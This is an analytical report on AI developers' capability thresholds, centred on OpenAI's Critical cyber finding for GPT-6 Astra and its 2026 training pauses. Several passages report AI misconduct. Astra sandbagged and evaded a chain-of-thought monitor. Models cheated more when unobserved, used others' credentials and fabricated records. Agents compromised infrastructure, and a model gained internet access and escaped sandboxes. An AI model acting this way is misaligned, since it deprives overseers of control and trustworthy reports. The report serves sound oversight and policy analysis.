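The model would probably be critical under Meta's version 2. If it can break into hardened systems, it might also break out of its training environment, so developing it further could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta still mixes capability and safeguards. It describes its thresholds as ratings of risk before mitigation, but a model that would uniquely enable a scenario is critical on that ground only if mitigation fails. None of Anthropic's three thresholds in the table concerns cyberattacks, so the model might not reach any of them.

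A capability label is hard to argue away because staff can test the model without its refusals, and the result doesn't depend on how highly they rate their own safeguards. The label can also trigger work on safeguards before any exist. OpenAI says it starts that work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has made a formal finding.

The drawback is that the label doesn't indicate how safe the model is to use. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical cyber threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's example of work for Terra is copying invoices into accounting software. A reader who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release" would misunderstand the announcement. If many such models came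 out without incident, readers might make the opposite mistake and start ignoring the word.

A label for residual risk comes closer to what the public wants to know, which is whether the model is dangerous in actual use. But a developer that calls its own model critical in this sense admits that it cannot make the model safe, so it has an incentive to conclude that one more safeguard will be enough. The label also comes too late to prompt the safeguards, because staff have to design and test them before they can say whether the risk remains. Meta partly avoids this problem with its High level, which requires safeguards before deployment.

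### High and vague lines

OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many", or how well protected a "hardened" one has to be. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests, so outsiders couldn't look up a score that would show whether a model had reached the threshold. Meta's 75 per cent figure is more exact, but it only separates models that need no further cyber testing from those that do. Meta also relies on inexact words, such as "substantially" and "uniquely", to define its critical level.

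One can also argue that the thresholds are too high. A model meets the zero-day condition only if it can find flaws of all severity levels, in many systems, without human intervention. A model that found only the most serious flaws and needed a person to approve one step would not meet it, even though a criminal gang could easily supply that person. That model would probably still have High capability and need safeguards before release, but OpenAI's requirements for development are stricter at Critical.

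OpenAI's biological thresholds seem to leave a different kind of gap. Its High threshold covers helping novices make known weapons, and its Critical threshold covers helping experts make new ones or a model working alone. Neither mentions a model that helps experts make a known, high-impact weapon. Meta has a separate outcome for this, in which a well-resourced group of skilled people obtains such a weapon or upgrades a weaker one. A model that could help experts could often help novices too, but not always, because experts can use advice that novices couldn't follow.

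Zvi objected when OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels. He conceded that they might have had no practical function, but said they had let him rate models on a scale from 0.0, for no danger, to 4.0, for a critical capability. With only two levels, the public learns that a model has crossed a threshold but not how close its predecessor came to it.

Some of the vagueness in these thresholds is deliberate and probably useful. If a threshold were an exact test score, developers would need to replace it every time models outgrew the test, and staff might train a model to score well without making it less dangerous. A threshold described in words lasts longer, but the developer must decide what the words mean just when an unwelcome answer would cost it money.

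Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would revise its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were nearing or reaching the critical thresholds. In late October 2026, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 wording of the Critical cyber threshold to Terra.

In November 2026 OpenAI also proposed a much more measurable threshold for developers to share. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing it on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers that wanted to go beyond the first threshold would have to meet safety criteria focused on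 monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

A perplexity threshold would reduce disagreement over words like "many", though developers would have to agree on which text to use. But it would not be tied to a particular harm. A model can become better at predicting text without becoming better at hacking, and specialised training can improve its hacking more than its general ability. The proposal could therefore add to the existing thresholds but would be a poor replacement for them.

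### When rivals catch up

A net-new test depends on what the developer compares the model with. If the comparison includes rivals' models, the baseline rises whenever a rival releases a more capable one. A model that would have been an alarming advance in January might add almost nothing by December, even though the world has become more dangerous. Every developer could then truthfully say that its model added little.

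OpenAI and Meta mostly avoid this problem in their criteria by comparing a model with a baseline of existing tools. OpenAI's baseline excludes frontier AI, and Meta's excludes general-purpose AI. Terra therefore meets the Critical threshold even though Astra reached it first. A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it measures how far AI as a whole has advanced since 2021 and gives little indication of how much danger one more release adds.

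For AI research, OpenAI compares the pace of progress with 2024. A fixed date matters even more here. Suppose research doubled in speed every year after 2024. By 2027 it would be eight times as fast, well past OpenAI's fivefold mark, but a developer that compared each year only with the one before would measure only a doubling each time.

Meta's word "uniquely" is less reliable because it is ambiguous. A rival's release could take a model out of this part of the definition if "uniquely" means that no other available model could enable the same scenario, but not if it means that nobody could carry out the scenario without AI. The condition that Meta added in version 2 reduces the problem, because a model can "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe even if another model could do the same.

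After classifying a model as Critical, OpenAI can take rivals into account when deciding how strong its safeguards must be, but the classification stays the same. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

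These conditions prevent a sudden drop in standards but perhaps not a gradual one. If several companies had the same rule, each could relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer without breaking its own policy. If that developer then relaxed its safeguards further, the others could follow. Each change might add little risk, but the total could still be large. OpenAI's test of overall risk would stop this decline only if staff compared each change with the original safeguards rather than the latest ones.

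### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Supporters of explicit risk thresholds want developers to limit either the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, or the probability of each kind of harm, with lower limits for more severe kinds. Behrens and Özcan's comparison shows that nuclear regulators use the second approach, permitting a lower probability for a large radioactive release than for a reactor failure.

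A risk threshold would account for factors that a capability threshold leaves out, such as who uses the model and how many people do. A hacking model poses a different risk if 200 vetted researchers use it than if 100 million people do, though its capability is the same. A numerical risk limit would also allow comparisons between areas. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether a Critical cyber model is as dangerous as a Critical biological one.

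Developers answer that such estimates are too uncertain to govern decisions, and a simple example supports this. Suppose a developer estimates the expected deaths per year from a model by multiplying four numbers: the attempted attacks, the share that get past the safeguards, the share of those that then succeed, and the deaths per successful attack. Each number could easily be ten times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, but the result could still easily be 100 times too high or too low. An estimate of one death a year would then be compatible with 100 deaths a year or one a century. If all four numbers were ten times too high, or all ten times too low, the result would be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

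Risk estimates are so uncertain that a developer that wanted to release a model could usually find reasonable assumptions that brought the estimate below the limit. A working exploit is much harder to explain away. This is the best reason to let a capability, rather than a calculated risk, trigger the duty to add safeguards.

Developers still have to judge risk when they set a capability threshold. OpenAI set its Critical level at finding zero-days in "many" hardened systems, which implies that finding them in only a few is less dangerous. That judgement depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, even if nobody writes down the figures. People who dislike rough numbers still rely on rough guesses, which outsiders can't check unless someone publishes them.

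The positions differ less in practice than in argument. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also says that it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the residual risk, and that it allows for safety margins. But it sets no numerical limit.

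Meta treats a model as uniquely enabling a scenario if the model introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity current methods cannot adequately characterise or bound. If Meta also cannot mitigate those risks, it classifies the model as critical. Meta therefore counts uncertainty against the model, whereas a limit on probability times severity cannot be applied when the probability is unknown.

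Risk estimates would be more useful for judging safeguards than for deciding when to require them. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer could publish a range for the remaining risk, with the assumptions behind it, so that outsiders could see which assumption matters most. For the hacking model, that might be the number of attackers who will try to use it or the share who get past its refusals. The developer can test the refusals but mostly has to guess how many attackers will try.

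## How a developer decides that a model has crossed the threshold

OpenAI has no single test for its Critical level, so the Safety Advisory Group has to weigh automated test scores and the findings of closer expert investigations, which OpenAI calls "deep dives". In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

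### What the scores mean

OpenAI calls the scores it sets in advance for its automated tests "indicative thresholds". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, explains how staff chose them for biology. In one test, the model must pick out every true statement about a virology experiment. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22 per cent, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert who does better than four in five colleagues.

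The table gives Astra's results on the biological tests. For the four High tests, the scores count refusals as correct answers.

| Level | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 63% |
| High | Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 45% |
| High | Answering questions that need hands-on experience | 80% | 90% |
| High | Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 63% |
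| Critical | Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their contents | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Critical | Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predicting how well viruses enter the cells of different animals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predicting mutations as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people could still change that conclusion.

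Counting refusals as correct can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. On the 60 questions about hands-on experience, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the threshold of 80 per cent. It declined to fully answer about 16 others. If it knew all those answers, its score would be 90 per cent. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a skilled user might be able to extract it.

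The Critical thresholds in biology are less firmly based than the High ones. OpenAI had no group of experts take the same tests for comparison, so it relied on internal discussion and, for three of the four, a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary. The tasks are also only proxies for the dangerous ability. Predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve requires some of the understanding that a weapon designer would need, but it is far from designing a human pathogen. The advisory group has to judge how well such a score indicates the real danger.

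### Drawing out a model's full ability

Testers try to get a model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. A model that fails when someone types in a single question may succeed with better instructions, software tools and several days to work. OpenAI varies the prompts and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. For the Critical tests in biology, OpenAI also uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.

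The length of a test can change its result. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. A genuine success proves that the model has an ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with more time or different tools, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound.

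A score can also overstate a model's ability. If the model saw the answers during training, it may remember them rather than work them out, a problem researchers call contamination. The lower-bound rule therefore holds only for results that come from the ability under test. This condition mattered for the best-known evidence about Astra.

### The finding on Astra

In early August 2026, internal tests of OpenAI's Astra model, which was still in development, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity over a few days. On 6 August, staff concluded from these results and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical capability, and OpenAI announced this the next day. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. OpenAI immediately tightened its security controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows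 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports, citing a White House official, that the company voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI spent the next 25 days collecting more evidence. It announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and published most of the details in the system card two days later.

The most striking result was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. ExploitBench is a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the repair, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its choosing on the target. The score combines the results of five attempts.

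That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold's zero-day condition concerns unknown flaws, and ExploitBench gives the model a known one. OpenAI also suspected contamination, because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

OpenAI's staff therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, though the task didn't require finding new flaws. This is better evidence than the perfect score, since Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran these tests with the wider permissions it gives to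 vetted security professionals, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

Another internal test used 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI runs in its own systems. All but one involved a zero-day. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

The expert assessments most closely matched the threshold's wording. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used software, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The specialists could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

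Astra's first attack on the browser worked after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. When someone opened a web page, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

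Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, ran a test of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

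### Whether the evidence fits the threshold's words

The zero-day condition requires working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is easy to accept that Astra met parts of this condition. It found real zero-days, several of them severe, and built working exploits for them. The specialists gave it no technical help, although they noticed that the first browser lacked protections, which an attacker working alone might have missed.

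It is harder to tell whether a model meets the "many hardened" part of the threshold. OpenAI describes only two successful expert-led attacks on hardened software, and Irregular's results cover a wider range of products but no fully hardened ones. If "many systems" means many installations, two flaws could be enough, because a popular browser or operating system runs on a very large number of machines, including some in hospitals and power companies. But OpenAI had to generalise from a few examples if the phrase means many different products.

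It's also unclear whether a browser counts as "critical". A browser doesn't control a power station, but it can give an attacker a way into the company that runs one. None of the tests that OpenAI described shows Astra taking control of industrial equipment.

The failures in Irregular's tests don't prove that Astra falls short, but they do show that the ability has limits under some conditions.

 OpenAI's conclusion was therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, given how quickly Astra broke the hardened software that the specialists chose.

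Three months later, stronger evidence emerged for the threshold's other condition, which is that a model carries out a new attack strategy from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest cyber test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems without being told how.

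GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's researchers said the results supported the conclusion that both models met OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

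Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits of the test. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so they skipped part of a "start to finish" attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and the testers switched off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results are good evidence that Astra can devise its own strategy, but weaker evidence that the strategy would work against a company whose security staff monitor its network.

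### Anthropic's line for Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged in the system card that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The two statements are compatible because CB-2 depends on the kind of weapon as well as the amount of help. A model could save a well-funded group months of work on a known agent and still add little to the design of a new one. OpenAI made a similar distinction for Astra in biology, where the model passed most of the laboratory troubleshooting tests but none of the biological design tests.

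The line between help with known agents and help with new ones is hard to apply, however, because some skills are needed for both. Someone who has designed a new pathogen still has to grow it and fix failed experiments, so help with known agents could also speed up work on new ones. A well-resourced group may already employ people who can supply the missing ideas, so it would need less help from a model to become dangerous than a less capable attacker would.

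Showing that a model is below a threshold takes a different kind of evidence from showing that it has crossed one. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it could point to working exploits. A developer that concludes a model is below the threshold has to argue that its search was thorough enough to have found the ability if the model had it.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it was confident that the model was Critical. To calculate when early restriction makes sense, let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the loss from restricting a model that turns out to be safe, and *L* the loss from failing to restrict a dangerous one.

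If the developer restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 - *p*) x *C*, because the restriction is wasted only if the model is safe. If it does not, its expected loss is *p* x *L*. Restricting is better when *p* x *L* is greater than (1 - *p*) x *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent, even though it is probably safe. Waiting until danger was more likely than not would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

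The cut-off depends heavily on *L*, rising to about 9 per cent when *L* is 10 and falling to 0.1 per cent when *L* is 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the restriction prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the cut-off in the main example would be about 4 per cent.

Nobody knows *C* for a model like Astra. It includes the developer's lost sales and the unrepaired flaws that defenders would have fixed with the model's help, and it grows with every week of delay. *L* is even harder to estimate, because nobody has seen the kind of attack that the Critical level describes. A company that counted only the losses it would bear itself, say 5 of the 50, would wait until the probability of danger reached about 17 per cent.

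Even without exact figures, the rule shows why the first response should be limited. Isolating a model and pausing the riskiest work for a few weeks is much less disruptive than cancelling the model, so weaker evidence can justify it. The developer can run more tests during the pause, then either lift the restrictions or make them permanent. OpenAI followed roughly this order, although it has not published a probability or a cut-off.

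No test can prove that an ability is absent, so "cannot rule out" would cover almost every model if taken literally. OpenAI must therefore mean that the evidence has passed some level of concern, but it hasn't said what level. If the level is too low, the company will restrict many harmless models and staff might start to treat the warning as routine, while a level that is too high would give no more protection than an ordinary finding.

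### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative once models reach its maximum score. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and it is considering retiring two of the four High tests in biology. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that the model is better than the test can measure, but not by how much, and a more capable successor would get the same score.

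Replacing a test takes time. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it the first time the institute tried them. The institute now believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it has measured.

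Small mistakes in a test can also reveal the answer. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test's software. OpenAI has retired that test too.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is a greater threat to findings that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag without being caught. Staff told the model to give wrong answers to a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. They then used another AI model to monitor Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of sandbagging.

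When staff also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11 per cent of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. It did not catch Astra at all on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

Astra was told to evade the monitor in these tests, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. When staff mentioned the monitor without telling Astra to evade it, the monitor caught about as much as before. Testers could expect to notice if GPT-5.6 Sol was holding back by reading its chain of thought, but they can't rely on this with Astra because it has the ability to evade monitoring.

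Sandbagging cannot produce a working exploit, so it casts no doubt on OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. It does weaken the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because the model may have hidden its abilities in those areas. In self-improvement, for example, Astra found the cause of 78 per cent of a set of real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI counted this as below its indicative threshold, but that conclusion assumes that the model was trying.

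Sandbagging can change the result of the decision rule. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing, and safe models always pass. If the tests catch 95 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1.2 per cent, below the 2 per cent cut-off in the earlier example. If sandbagging cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, a pass lowers the probability only to about 11 per cent, and the developer should still restrict the model.

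### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but said the low rates were not substantial evidence either way because Astra was so often aware of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

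Evaluation awareness mostly affects alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do. Capability tests are less vulnerable, because a model that knows it is being tested still has to be able to write the exploit. Awareness would distort a capability test if it led the model to deliberately underperform. It also matters for a Critical model because one of the two dangers OpenAI has to guard against is the model taking harmful actions on its own.

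*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), a study by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

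A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of guesses that beliefs about the purpose affect the results, but the study covers only six models and matches the tests to real cases only approximately.

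*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports the more familiar result in a small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent after an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the behaviour of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task. Taken with the OpenAI study, it suggests that testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use.

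On 3 December OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that more capable models recognise artificial tests more easily. Infobae explains that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not fool the next, because the newer model notices made-up data or inconsistent replies from its tools. Even simulations based on real conversations can have this fault. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Those audits have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

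Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds dangerous behaviour only after the model has had a chance to act. Outsiders have also begun to check the tests. In November the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to assess how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

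## What the designation requires while the model is still being developed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level in any of the three tracked areas until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first faced this rule in August 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It stopped some of its training and continued the rest. When it designated Astra as Critical, it had not published anything called a Critical standard.

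### What ends a halt

The rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. The company has a separate duty to ensure that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development, so it must decide how much protection is enough and provide it.

OpenAI had done much of this work for High capability by April 2025. An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, along with security controls. OpenAI did not set out a separate standard for Critical capability.

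The wording leaves it unclear how strict and how broad the halt is. It appears in a column of "guidelines", and OpenAI doesn't define "development", which could mean only training that makes a model more capable or also include testing. A ban on testing would be self-defeating, because staff have to run a model to learn how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI also asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours stopping some work rather than all of it. The timing is clearer, since the extra safeguards also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

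The 2023 rule was stricter as written, because OpenAI could not have ended a halt by writing a standard. However, it relied on scoring models with their safeguards in place, a method the company later dropped. Meta's 2025 rule was looser, since it applied only to risks that Meta could not mitigate.

Suppose a developer finds that a model is critical and writes strict security requirements for it the next day. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, development could resume once the requirements were written, although the company would still have to meet them. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, development would stay halted until the safeguarded model scored High or lower. Under Meta's 2025 rule, development would not have to stop at all if Meta believed, when it made the finding, that it could contain the model.

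### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times between July and September 2026, sometimes after security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and sometimes because of Astra's cyber capability.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are separate software environments for running programs. In its research clusters, OpenAI also paused inference (running a trained model) for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

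When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra on 7 August, it paused internal work on the model, except work that already met stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but did not give the dates. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff studied how models behaved in smaller runs. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

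OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. When it designated Astra as Critical four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The September pause began after a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

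| Start of the stop | What OpenAI stopped | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service used for training | Some training resumed later, under tighter restrictions |
| After the July incident | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Job by job |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | As each job met them |
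| Summer, exact date not given | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| Summer, exact date not given | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and other tool use by the most capable models | 1 October |

Of these stops, only the pause of 7 August followed directly from the possibility that Astra was Critical. The stops in July and September followed security incidents. OpenAI has described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident and said it "did not halt all research", but its August announcement gave both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI might have paused for much of the same time over a less capable model whose agents behaved in the same way.

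### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

OpenAI's own account implies that its August requirements were the Critical standard, although it didn't call them that. The company tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability, stopped the Astra work that fell short of them, and allowed the rest to continue. On 7 August, Axios similarly described the slowdown as something the company's framework required. The requirements covered isolation, network access, monitoring and the protection of model weights. By 18 August, OpenAI was describing the safeguards for Astra as its strictest level.

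The rule's wording supports this interpretation, because it requires OpenAI to have "specified" a standard but not to publish one. The Safety Advisory Group's reports are internal, and the framework's promise of public disclosure applies to major deployments. OpenAI could therefore have adopted a full Critical standard in early August without telling anyone outside the company.

The opposite reading, that OpenAI bypassed the rule, comes from comparing the framework with what the company published. For each safeguard, the framework calls for a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. OpenAI's August announcements describe many controls for training but seldom give such a level. The time limits for responding to alerts are an exception. OpenAI also wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so some research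 had resumed while staff were still working out the rules.

In 2025, AI Lab Watch criticised the lack of a stated level of assurance, though it was not judging what OpenAI did in August. Without one, outsiders can't tell a Critical standard from a list of sensible precautions.

The halt rule does not look strong on either reading. If the August list was the standard, OpenAI published it within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, so the rule itself stopped almost nothing, and the delays came from making each job meet the list. If the list was not the standard, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development and did not. The published evidence is consistent with OpenAI having acted on the rule's purpose without being able to show that it followed the wording.

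In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but this was not the expected update, because it described the Preparedness Framework as the continuing foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

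OpenAI wants the revision it announced on 18 August to cover training and deployment together. On 29 September it published practices for reinforcement learning and said it was working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those practices don't cover internal or external deployment. No revised framework seems to have appeared by December 2026. OpenAI had said it expected to publish one by then, but had not promised to.

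The order matters because a standard written in advance limits what a company can decide later. OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged for itself that its largest run met them, and restarted the run three weeks after announcing them. It was also preparing a valuable product for release. Even an honest company would find it hard to set a demanding standard under those conditions.

In August 2026, 16 months after April 2025, OpenAI still had no standard. It could have written a provisional one stating, for instance, which kinds of escape it had to test for and who could approve a restart. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody in April 2025 knew enough about Astra or the July attack to write good requirements. That would justify changing a standard later, but it is a weaker excuse for not having one.

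### Keeping a model inside its training environment

According to its November account of risk management, OpenAI now uses several barriers to contain frontier models during training. Sandboxes limit a model's permissions, and virtual machines, which are simulated computers, separate a job from the physical machine. Network barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the live internet. The company considers this necessary given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

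The barriers also have to cover software that processes the model's output, because an attacker can hide instructions or malicious code in the data and use that software as a route out. In August OpenAI extended its isolation rules to such software. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them. The network controls are meant to ensure that breaking into a single job or service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

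OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. During the September pause, the models found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. These let the models escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems before training resumed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other organisations.

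OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is modest reassurance about a model like Astra, which may be able to exploit much harder routes.

The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

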